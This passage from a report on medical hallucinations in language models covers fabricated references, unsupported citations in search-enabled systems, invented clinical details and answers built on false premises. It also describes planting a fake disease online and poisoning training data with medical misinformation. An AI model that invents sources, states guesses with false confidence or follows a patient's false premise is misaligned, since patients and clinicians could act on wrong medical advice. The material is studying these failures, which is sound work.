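For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe adds almost nothing beyond knowing which set a question came from, and on exam questions alone it is only slightly better than chance. Llama 3.1's probe does work within each exam, and a probe trained on one exam still scored 0.76 or more on the other. It transferred less well from exams to the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions (0.61 to 0.63). Llama 3.1 was also by far the most accurate of the four models, so perhaps a usable sign of error appears only in models that know a fair amount, much as the author question worked for GPT-4 and failed for small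 models.

Even Llama 3.1's probe would raise many false alarms. Llama 3.1 got about 208 of every 1,000 questions wrong. A probe set to catch 90% of those errors would flag roughly 450 answers, of which about 265 would be correct.

Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to correct the answers by changing the neurons that best predicted errors. This was not significantly better than changing random neurons in any of the 16 combinations of model and question set, although several had too few wrong answers for a fair test. The researchers conclude that being able to read a signal in a model doesn't mean one can control the model with it. A simpler reason may also be that changing neurons can't make a model give a right answer it never learned. Ferrando's group made a model decline to answer, which requires no further knowledge. Letting the models say "I don't know" would have brought Vankadaru's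 experiment closer to what patients need.

None of these studies looked inside a model while it wrote a medical reference or a prevalence figure. Their results may not apply to those tasks, because an exam question offers a short list of answers and probes trained on one kind of question often failed on another.

### Why the answer sounds certain

References have no standard way to mark doubt, and writers who aren't sure of a page number look it up, so reference lists in the training text almost never contain the word "probably". A model that imitates these lists will state an invented page number with no more hedging than a real one.

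Generated text also doesn't show how likely each word was. If a model gives *Neurology* a 30% chance of being the next word and the program picks it, the finished text looks the same as if the chance had been 99%. Some trace of the difference may remain in the model's internal numbers, which the reader doesn't see.

Further training of the base model made GPT-4's probabilities a poorer guide to its accuracy, as the OpenAI charts showed. But such training can also teach a model to admit ignorance, if developers choose examples that do so. Google's developers included examples of declining to answer in Gemma 2's training and reported better scores for factual accuracy, according to Ferrando and colleagues.

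Even then, what the model says about its knowledge can be wrong. Ferrando's group asked Gemma 2 to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it was sure that it knew a given entity. It leaned towards "yes" even for entities it had got entirely wrong. The group also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements such as that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The researchers excluded every question that the model declined, so the feature was active before answers that the model still gave.

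The probability a model assigns to its own words helps identify wrong medical answers for some models but not others. Vankadaru and colleagues used it as a baseline for spotting wrong answers, with an AUC of 0.76 for Llama 3.1, 0.74 for BioMistral and 0.50, or chance level, for Meditron. The AUC for PMC-LLaMA was 0.27, so wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. The mix of question sets may also distort these figures. Whether a model declines to answer is a cruder sign of its confidence, and in the EBMQA test, Claude 3's refusals only weakly indicated which questions were hard.

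### Telling the model not to invent

Many users add a warning such as "do not make up references", but there is little evidence that this is enough. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "existing references", and it still invented almost half. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but it filled in many wrong details. Neither study ran the same prompts without the warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

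Kalai and colleagues' test of stated penalties is better evidence, because the models declined more often as the penalty rose. An instruction can therefore change how readily a model declines, but it can't make the model better at identifying which answers are wrong. A user who sees fewer references after adding a warning can't assume that the remaining ones are real. Asking several times in a fresh chat who wrote a cited paper is likely to be more useful than a warning, and looking up the title is better than either.

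Developers ask their models to be open about doubt. In May 2024, the first public draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and to convey no more or less confidence than it has.

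By either standard, a confidently stated fabricated reference is about the worst possible result. But OpenAI's ranking gives only an order, so it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it states a prevalence. The problem with Anthropic's rule is that it assumes the model has a fairly accurate level of confidence to convey.

### No signal, or a signal that goes unused?

Cossio describes a mathematical proof that no language model can prevent itself from hallucinating. For each successive version of a model, the proof defines the correct answer to some question as something other than what that version gives. Every question has exactly one correct output by definition, so "I don't know" would usually count as a hallucination too. The proof shows that no model can be right about everything, but it is little help in judging whether a model can know that it is guessing, or whether a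 chatbot could decline to give a prevalence it never learned.

The other reading is that the model has a signal that it is inventing, but its answer leaves this out. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* leans this way and says of language models that "they just don't know they know what they don't know". That claims a little too much, because a spread across ten answers can inform someone who compares them, but the model writing one answer has not seen the other nine.

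The experiments on known and unknown names support the second reading more strongly, because the signal exists within a single run and changing it changes whether the model answers. For unfamiliar names, the second reading is therefore mostly right, and better training could turn more inventions into refusals. The first reading fits consistent errors better. When a model names Hillier and Lieberman three times out of three, or gives the national rate of ALS for every group, repeated sampling finds no disagreement, and the exam results from the weaker medical models suggest that there may be little internal signal either. A rare fact about a well-known disease could fit either reading. Nobody has yet tested this by recording these features while a model writes a medical reference and then checking whether the paper exists.

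## 2024 to 2026: real sources that do not support the claim

Letting a chatbot search before it answers gets rid of most fabricated references but not of unsupported citations.

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gives an example from a model with access to medical databases. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, the model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a PMID. That PMID belongs to a real article about eye disease, with no mention of vaccines. The 91% figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, so only the PMID was wrong.

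### How a search-enabled answer is made

Products differ in the details, but most go through something like these five steps, and each can fail:

1. Query. The model turns the question into search terms. If someone asks how common ALS is among Black Americans and the query leaves out "Black", the search will mostly find national figures. The model may also not search at all. In Jeong's test, DeepSeek-V4 had ten biomedical search tools and used none of them on 31% of the questions.
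2. Retrieval. A search engine returns documents, matching either the words of the query or its general meaning. Matching by meaning can produce near misses. When Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, searched this way for support for a sentence about chlorotoxin, they got a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin.
3. Selection. The system keeps a few passages and drops the rest, which may include the one table with the right figure.
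4. Writing. The model writes its answer with the passages in its input. Nothing stops it from adding things it learned in training.
5. Attachment. The model, or a separate program, puts links next to the sentences. A link can end up beside the wrong sentence, or beside one that the model wrote from memory.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this last case post-rationalization. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from retrieved documents.) They call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the source. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

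A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a citation is faithful, so van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and supplied either a document with the answer or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of that activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed the model's tendency to add a citation.

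An important early step was matching names. If "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, the model's internal activity marked the name as found in the document, which pushed the model towards citing. The activity at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. So the citation can come from a shortcut that runs alongside the answer, regardless of where the answer came from.

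If larger models use the same shortcut, it would work poorly in medicine, because every paper on ALS contains the name "ALS" but very few contain a given prevalence figure. But this result comes from one small model answering one-fact questions, and commercial chatbots may work differently.

If a linked page supports a claim, readers can check the claim there even when the citation is unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't take the claim from that page. The danger is that a claim written from memory is only as reliable as the model's memory, and a link added afterwards may make it look as though someone had looked it up.

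### SourceCheckup

The best-known test of whether sources support the medical claims they are cited for is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). They downloaded 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and r/AskDocs (a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions). GPT-4 wrote one question from each page, which gave 1,200 questions that no model could have memorised from an existing exam.

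On 20 January 2024, the researchers put the questions to five systems and asked each for a short answer with a list of sources. One was GPT-4 with web search, and the other four answered without searching the web.

GPT-4 then split each answer into separate statements. For example, one sentence said that iron overload disease affects 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain gene variant, and GPT-4 turned it into two statements, one for each sex. The researchers downloaded every linked page that worked and had GPT-4 compare every statement with every page. A statement counted as supported if at least one page linked in the same answer backed it up.

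This rule is lenient, since a statement passes even if the supporting page was cited for a different statement. Wu and colleagues chose it because they couldn't reliably tell which link belonged to which statement.

Doctors checked each stage. One doctor found that all 100 questions in a sample could be answered and matched their source page. The same doctor found that all 330 statements in another sample came from the original answers, though GPT-4 had missed six others. Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority view on 88% of them.

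| System | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported | Working links that supported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% | 43.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 64.6% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 67.8% |

Search helped a great deal, but about three statements in ten still had no support, apparently because answers often included information that the cited pages did not. Nearly every page that GPT-4 cited after a search supported something in the answer (last column), so the pages were mostly relevant. But the average answer made 6.2 statements and cited only 1.7 working pages.

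Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes two cases in which GPT-4 cited a source that did not support its claim. In one, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. In the other, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited had found the opposite.

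Some answers lacked support because they cited no sources. GPT-4 with search gave none in more than 20% of its answers, although the prompt explicitly asked it to search. If all of those answers were counted as failures, then roughly two-thirds of the answers with sources were fully supported, compared with 54% of all answers.

### Why whole answers do worse than single statements

An answer is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If each of ten statements has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are is

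0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a system could support nine statements in ten and still include at least one unsupported statement in about two-thirds of its answers. Long answers are the most likely to contain one. Gemini Pro averaged only 2.6 statements per answer, which made full support easier to achieve, but it still ranked last.

Unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. GPT-4 with search supported 69.4% of its statements and made about six per answer, so if each statement's support were independent of the others, only about 10% of its answers would have been fully supported. The actual figure was 54.3%, which means that some answers have support throughout while others have little or none. This makes sense, because one broken or missing link can leave every statement in an answer without support.

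The source of the questions also made a large difference. GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of those from Reddit. A single page often answers a Mayo Clinic question, whereas a Reddit question may need several. Wu and colleagues also suggest that questions from the public may contain false assumptions that a model does not correct. Most patients' questions are probably more like those on Reddit, so the overall average may overstate how well the answers patients get are supported.

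The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025 with newer models. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, in that version, between 50% and 90% of answers from seven models were not fully supported, and about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. The share for GPT-4 with search had been almost exactly the same a year earlier.

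### Med-V1 and the effect of citation style

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of a reference affects its reliability. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions that experts had already answered with citations, repeating each question under seven instructions. Five specified a standard reference style, one only a PMID and one only a DOI. The models seem to have worked from memory, since Jin and colleagues attribute differences between the models to how well they had memorised DOIs.

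The researchers used a PubMed tool to look up the record matching each reference. If it found one, they gave the title and abstract to Med-V1, a small model they had trained to judge whether a source supports a claim. They call a citation a "content hallucination" if the record exists but doesn't even partly support the claim, which this report counts as an unsupported citation.

| Requested format | References matched to a PubMed record | Matched but unsupported, GPT-4o | Matched but unsupported, GPT-5 |
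|---|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA or Vancouver | 61–83% | 43–56% (all five styles) | 45–53% (all five styles) |
| APA or MLA | 45–50% | as above | as above |
| DOI only | Few | Over 80% | 47.5% |
| PMID only | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

PMIDs were the most likely to exist and the least likely to support the claim. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any number below the newest one belongs to some paper, and an eight-digit PMID that a model makes up will usually match a real article about something else. For one claim about emollients (skin moisturisers), GPT-5 gave the PMID of a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery. Most possible DOIs are unassigned, and most of the DOIs that the models wrote matched no record.

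Jeong found the same problem in the reference answers that a language model had written for his test questions. Nearly all of their PMIDs led to real records, but about 74% of those records didn't support the claim.

Jin and colleagues conclude that citation format can change how reliable the facts are. This is clearly right for PMIDs, but the differences between the other styles are less convincing, because the researchers counted a reference as fabricated whenever the PubMed tool failed to match it. NLM, AMA and Vancouver references shorten journal names much as PubMed does, while APA and MLA spell them out, so the tool may be better at matching the shortened names.

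GPT-5 wrote far more than GPT-4o but was no better at supporting its claims. When giving references in Vancouver style, GPT-5 made 36.3 claims per answer, and only 8.3 of those had a matching record that supported them. The experts made 10.3 claims per answer.

The rates of around 50% probably exaggerate the problem. Jin and colleagues also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations from doctors' clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025, and it found full or partial support for only 54.2% of them. The remaining 45.8% would count as hallucinations under the definition applied to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Some guideline writers do cite loosely, but a checker given only the abstract will also miss support that appears only in the full paper.

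Med-V1 marked about 5% of the guideline citations as contradicting their source. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. One guideline cited a small trial to support the claim that exercise before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial found no lasting benefit over that period.

### Research agents and medical search assistants

Jeong tested research agents, which are models that run many searches in a row before writing a report. He gave three open models (DeepSeek-V4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1) search tools and thousands of biomedical questions that science hasn't settled. Of the 4,863 citations he audited, only 0.7% led to no source. He checked whether 4,649 of the real citations supported the claims they were cited for, and 15.9% didn't.

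The 15.9% figure depends on the checker. It came from GLM-5.1, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gave 10.6%. Checking only abstracts doesn't seem to have affected the result much, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. A stricter definition of support would change the figure more, because GLM-5.1 rated only 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting their claims and another 46.7% as partially supporting them.

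*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions about general subjects. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate at which cited sources supported the claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

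That is plausible, but the scoring may account for part of the drop. When a link came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every sentence before it that had no link of its own. A report with long passages and few links would then fail on sentences that the link was never meant to cover. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that agents should connect each important claim to specific evidence, which would also mean testers no longer had to guess which sentences a link covers.

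Doctors increasingly use search assistants built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could find all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but they classified references by whether they were genuine, not by whether they supported the advice. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries rated OpenEvidence's answers on ten common conditions. They judged about 88% completely or almost entirely accurate, and gave a lower score, 75%, for argument and evidence. These ratings are overall impressions, and a clinician who knows the subject can recognise a correct answer without opening the links, so high accuracy ratings are weak evidence that the citations support the answers.

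### Searching twice

MedCite searches for papers before and after the model writes its answer, to improve the links between statements and sources. The system first retrieves papers from PubMed, which the model cites in its answer. It then runs a new search for each statement, picks the papers that fit, and adds them to the first set.

Wang and colleagues compared this with doing only one or the other. The table gives their GPT-4o results on two sets of biomedical questions, BioASQ and PubMedQA, in that order.

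| Method | Correct short answers | Statements fully supported | Citations that give at least partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve first, then write and cite | 92.6%, 75.6% | 53.9%, 51.3% | 57.3%, 55.3% |
| Write from memory, then find citations | 87.7%, 50.6% | 79.6%, 75.9% | 81.0%, 82.4% |
| MedCite | 92.6%, 75.6% | 84.9%, 84.5% | 83.9%, 89.4% |

The middle row shows that support is an imperfect measure of quality. On PubMedQA, GPT-4o answered only about half of the questions correctly from memory, yet a later search found full support for three-quarters of its statements. A statement can be true and well supported but irrelevant to the question, or it can rest on the only paper that supports it.

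MedCite's answers are as accurate as those from retrieval alone, and its citations are much better. But with UltraMedical, a smaller medical model, 45% of MedCite's citations on BioASQ gave at least partial support, compared with 62% when the model wrote from memory and cited afterwards.

This remedy also conflicts somewhat with the idea of faithfulness, because MedCite's second search deliberately finds sources for sentences that already exist, the practice Wallat and colleagues warn about. This seems acceptable if the reader wants to verify a claim, but a search for papers that match a sentence tends to favour those that agree with it. A fairer search would also look for contrary evidence.

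### Can a model check another model?

Nearly all the figures above come from one language model judging another's citations, and the judging model can also make mistakes. The table shows how closely these models agreed with people. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Study | Checker | Agreement with people | People with each other |
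|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 88% with the majority of three doctors | 85.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Kappa 0.41 on both tasks | Kappa 0.83 and 0.66 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Kappa 0.59 and 0.54 | Same |
| Jeong | Two language models | Kappa 0.29 and 0.51 with a non-expert | Not reported |

For Wang and colleagues, the two values are for judging whether a statement has full support and whether a single citation gives any support.

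Stanford HAI says that GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is true, but the comparison is uneven because a majority view is steadier than any one doctor's. GPT-4 agreed with individual doctors about 85% of the time, which is still a good result and almost the same as the doctors' rate of agreement with each other.

Wu and colleagues also had doctors review 110 statements that the checker had marked as unsupported, all from GPT-4 with search. The doctors agreed with the checker on 105. The finding that about 30% of GPT-4 with search's statements lacked support is therefore fairly reliable, though the exact figure is not. Jeong's 15.9% is much less certain. His two model checkers agreed well (kappa 0.755), but models can make the same mistakes, and he is still waiting for medical experts to review the results.

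Med-V1 has only three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so it is small enough to run on millions of citations. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1.5 million pairs of claims and abstracts that a panel of larger models had labelled. On five sets of biomedical claims, it matched the reference labels about 73% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-5, while small models without this training managed about 51%.

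Even the best checkers disagreed with the reference labels on more than a quarter of the claims. Two annotators reviewed 200 of Med-V1's supposed errors and decided that in about 70% of them, either its verdict was also acceptable or the claim was badly worded. They could see Med-V1's reasoning, which may have swayed them, but their judgments still suggest that whether a source supports a claim is often a matter of opinion.

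An imperfect checker can still help repair answers. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks each claim in an answer separately and corrects the ones that fail. Suppose that 70 of 100 statements have support and a checker is right 88% of the time, on supported and unsupported statements alike. It would catch about 26 of the 30 unsupported statements and wrongly flag about eight of the 70 supported ones. About one in 18 of the statements it did not flag would lack support, compared with three in ten before checking.

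In the defibrillator case, the cited source gives no dose for a monophasic machine, so a rewrite of the flagged statement based on that source could only drop the dose or discuss biphasic machines instead. The answer would then score better on support but give the reader less information. That seems acceptable for a dose, where a wrong number could do harm, but a test that measures only support would not detect the lost information.

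A source can also support a claim without being good evidence for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation, which depends on the study's design, its age and the people it covered. Med-V1 doesn't assess study quality, so it gives sentences that accurately report weak and strong trials the same score.

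## 2025 and 2026: invented diseases, findings and other clinical detail

A medical answer can be wrong even if it cites nothing. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* says that the safety organisation ECRI, in its 2026 report on health technology hazards, found that chatbots had even invented anatomy. Models can also invent symptoms, test values, mechanisms and treatments. A reader who wants to check a paragraph on how a disease damages the eyelids has little to search for except the name of the disease.

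Researchers usually test for invented clinical detail by putting something made up into a question and checking whether the model challenges it or explains it as if it were real.

### Why a false premise works

A model generates its answer as a continuation of the question. A case description that mentions a nonexistent test still reads like a case description, and in the training text an interpretation normally comes next. Real case descriptions rarely include nonexistent tests, so the training text contains few replies that point one out. An invented name can also influence the answer. For example, the ending "-itis" makes inflammation a likely subject.

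Ferrando's group found an "unknown name" feature in Gemma 2 that can lead the model to decline to answer when asked directly about a name it doesn't know. It is not known whether the feature still has this effect when an invented test is one detail among twenty in a question about treatment.

Training probably adds to the problem. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) suggest that chatbots learn to equate being helpful with answering the question asked, because their reward often depends on the person who asked it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more broadly that human preferences reward presentation over facts. It cites a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' for quality and empathy, although nobody had separately checked the answers' accuracy. The study didn't train a model on those ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

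### One false term in a patient's case

A team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the best-known experiment in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the design. The team wrote fictional patient cases, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test, and gave them to several leading models. They then repeated the test with a line added to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate.

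Without the warning, the models routinely explained the false term, often confidently and in detail. Medical Economics (2025) reports hallucination rates of up to 83%. With the warning, errors fell by nearly half. That is a large improvement from one sentence, but the models still described something imaginary in many cases.

This result is more encouraging than the evidence on telling models not to invent references, because the team ran the same cases with and without the warning. However, every case contained a false term, so a chatbot could do very well by questioning every rare disease, even though it would be of little use to patients who have one. The experiment didn't test whether the warning also makes models doubt real terms.

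Omar's group published a second study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, on false claims in clinical notes and social media. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Omar has also said that hallucination rates rise when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

### Forty-five things that don't exist in orthodontics

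Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, describe in more detail how models respond to invented names. Between 26 May and 2 June 2026, they put 100 questions about orthodontics to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, all without search. Forty-five questions contained something made up. In 20 it was the subject, and in the other 25 it was a detail in a realistic question, such as an imaginary brace listed among real ones.

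Only 50 of the 225 answers to these questions expressed any doubt. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged most often, in 42% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 least often, in 9%. Software detected hedging by searching for 36 wording patterns, so it could have missed a blunt correction phrased another way.

Allaf and Ozcan then counted the answers with clinically important errors, meaning errors that could change a patient's treatment. Their definition covered invented treatment protocols, outdated clinical claims and wrong numbers, but not invented products, people or trials. Such errors appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to questions with a false premise (26.7%) and five of the 275 answers to ordinary questions (1.8%).

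That contrast overstates the effect of the false premise, because the study counted invented protocols only when the question contained something made up. Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge this and don't claim that models never invent protocols in reply to ordinary questions.

The rate of clinically important errors was 29.0% when the trick question was about something made up and 24.8% when it mentioned the made-up thing only in passing. Models therefore did about as badly on the second kind, which a confused student might plausibly ask, as on the first.

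The models also tended to fail on the same questions. Their rates of clinically important error across all 100 questions ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly. But a study this small could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The study also didn't test the newest models of mid-2026.

### Numbers with no source

The same study is one of the few to check unsourced numbers by hand. Software flagged 53 of the 500 answers because they contained several numbers and few or no citations that it could verify. Allaf and Ozcan rated each answer separately, without seeing which model had written it.

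| Verdict on the numbers | Answers |
|---|---|
| Acceptable but unsourced | 36 |
| At least one wrong value | 9 |
| Could not be decided | 8 |

So about two-thirds of the flagged answers contained ungrounded statistics that an expert would still accept, which is consistent with the ALS example. The two researchers were the only raters, and they used a generous standard, accepting any value within the range that current sources support. They agreed on every verdict of "wrong".

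### A disease called bixonimania

All these experiments put the false information in the question, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, put it on the internet. In early 2024, her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens makes the eyelids sore and discoloured. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it.

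In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher explains that she wanted to show her students how text from the web gets into language models. She credited the work on the disease to a fictional researcher at a fictional university because she expected this to make the disease look credible. She also left plenty of clues for human readers. The name of the fake paper's lead author translates roughly as "the lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section says the whole paper is made up.

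Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

Some of those answers came from questions that named the disease and others from descriptions of symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the more likely causes and mentioned screens and blue light.

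One chatbot said that the disease, which does not exist, affected one person in 90,000, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. The chatbot may have made up the figure or taken it from the planted material, which included a blog post whose title was a question about how many people had the disease.

The medical journal *Cureus* also published a paper that cited a hoax preprint as genuine, and later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the models more likely to present the disease as real.

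### Inventing a detail or repeating a planted one

Models give similar answers in the Mount Sinai and bixonimania experiments, but for different reasons. No source describes the made-up test in the Mount Sinai experiment, so the model invents whatever it adds. In the bixonimania experiment, the model repeats an existing source more or less accurately.

The wording of an answer sometimes shows whether the model invented a detail or took it from the planted texts. Copilot's sentence about an intriguing and rare condition would suit almost any unfamiliar name, so it could be invented. Gemini's mention of blue light probably came from the planted texts, unless the question had mentioned it. The ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry, so a model going by the name alone would more likely have written about mood. When a chatbot given only symptoms brings up the name, it must have got the name from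 a source other than the question.

To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, so only the blog posts can have been online when Copilot answered. Developers usually need months to turn web pages into a finished model, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine. If Copilot had a source at all, it most likely found a blog post through a live search. The answer is therefore weak evidence of how false text passes through training, which is what Osmanovic Thunström set out to show.

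Other research suggests that models can also absorb false text during training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks didn't change, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also built a filter that compares answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful answers, though roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

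Inventing a claim and repeating a planted one need different remedies. A model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure should invent less, but it may still repeat a planted claim that it has just read on a web page. Comparing ten answers to the same question wouldn't help, because all ten might repeat the claim. To prevent this, the system must judge the source, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that models may fail to recognise unreliable sources.

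### Does search help?

Search should help when a term appears nowhere online, because finding nothing is a good reason for doubt. But if the only pages about a disease are fake, search can do harm by supplying them. Bixonimania was an extreme case because there were no genuine pages about it to outrank the fake ones, whereas false claims about diabetes would have to compete with much sound material.

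Search can also bring corrections into chatbots' answers. In March 2026, Perplexity still described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT described it as probably made up or a fringe idea. *Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April, and Straight Arrow News found soon afterwards that chatbots seemed to be identifying the disease as fake. By then a search would have returned news stories about the hoax, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had become better at spotting fakes. A better test would use an invented disease that journalists haven't exposed.

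### Do real patients ask such questions?

One objection to these experiments is that patients don't ask about imaginary braces. The tests are also built to be hard. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a set of cancer questions with hidden false assumptions, researchers told the model writing the questions to choose assumptions that could "trigger LLM error". Failure rates on such questions therefore don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

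Real patients also ask questions that contain mistaken premises. Sambara and colleagues used GPT-5 to search 33,090 exchanges between patients and doctors on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs from 2013 to 2022. They were looking for cases in which the doctor had corrected an assumption and answered a different question from the one the patient asked. In one example, modelled on real posts, someone who has just found a small bump under an arm asks for the best treatment for lymphoma. A doctor would say that lymphoma is rare and that the bump is probably harmless.

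The researchers kept 1,103 exchanges, or about 3.3%. The real share is probably higher, because they left out cases that depended on pictures or on other comments. A doctor checked 60 exchanges that GPT-5 had not flagged and found one that should have been. If that rate held for all the unflagged exchanges, the total would be about 5%, but with a sample of only 60 it could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The doctors may have made some mistakes, and people may write to a chatbot differently from how they write to a forum.

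The researchers then gave 100 of these questions to five models. The table shows the percentage of answers that corrected at least one false assumption and the percentage that still gave the patient what they asked for. In the "told" column, the prompt listed the false assumptions. In the last two columns, a medical retrieval system added five passages of text.

| Model | Corrected | Still answered | Still answered, when told | Corrected, with retrieval | Still answered, with retrieval |
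|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 | 60 | 75 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 | 33 | 69 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 74 | 39 | 43 | 52 |
| MedGemma | 71 | 74 | 40 | 36 | 43 |
| Qwen 3 | 72 | 80 | 49 | 67 | 63 |

GPT-5 corrected a false assumption in 88 answers and gave the requested information in 73, so at least 61 did both. For example, it warned a woman with diabetes and a red, painful toe not to remove a splinter herself, then explained how to do it. A doctor would have sent her for urgent care. Doctors examined ten GPT-5 answers closely, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

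Recognising the false premise therefore isn't enough. Even when the prompt listed the mistakes, the best model gave the requested answer a third of the time. The scoring is strict, since any instructions for removing a splinter counted as a failure, even if the answer also advised going to hospital. But a frightened reader may well follow the instructions and ignore that advice.

With retrieved passages added, all five models corrected fewer false assumptions but also gave the requested answer less often. Perhaps passages about treating lymphoma draw attention away from whether the patient has it.

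These questions contain mistaken beliefs about real things, not invented diseases, so they don't show how often a patient's question would lead a chatbot to describe something imaginary. They do show that ordinary questions can invite an answer a doctor would withhold. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced his salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT questioned his plan.

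A model that challenges more premises will also challenge some true ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that weak checking of premises makes answers to general questions worse. *MedRedFlag* can't measure this harm because a doctor had corrected the patient in every exchange it contains.

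## 2025 and 2026: how often newer models invent references, with search off and on

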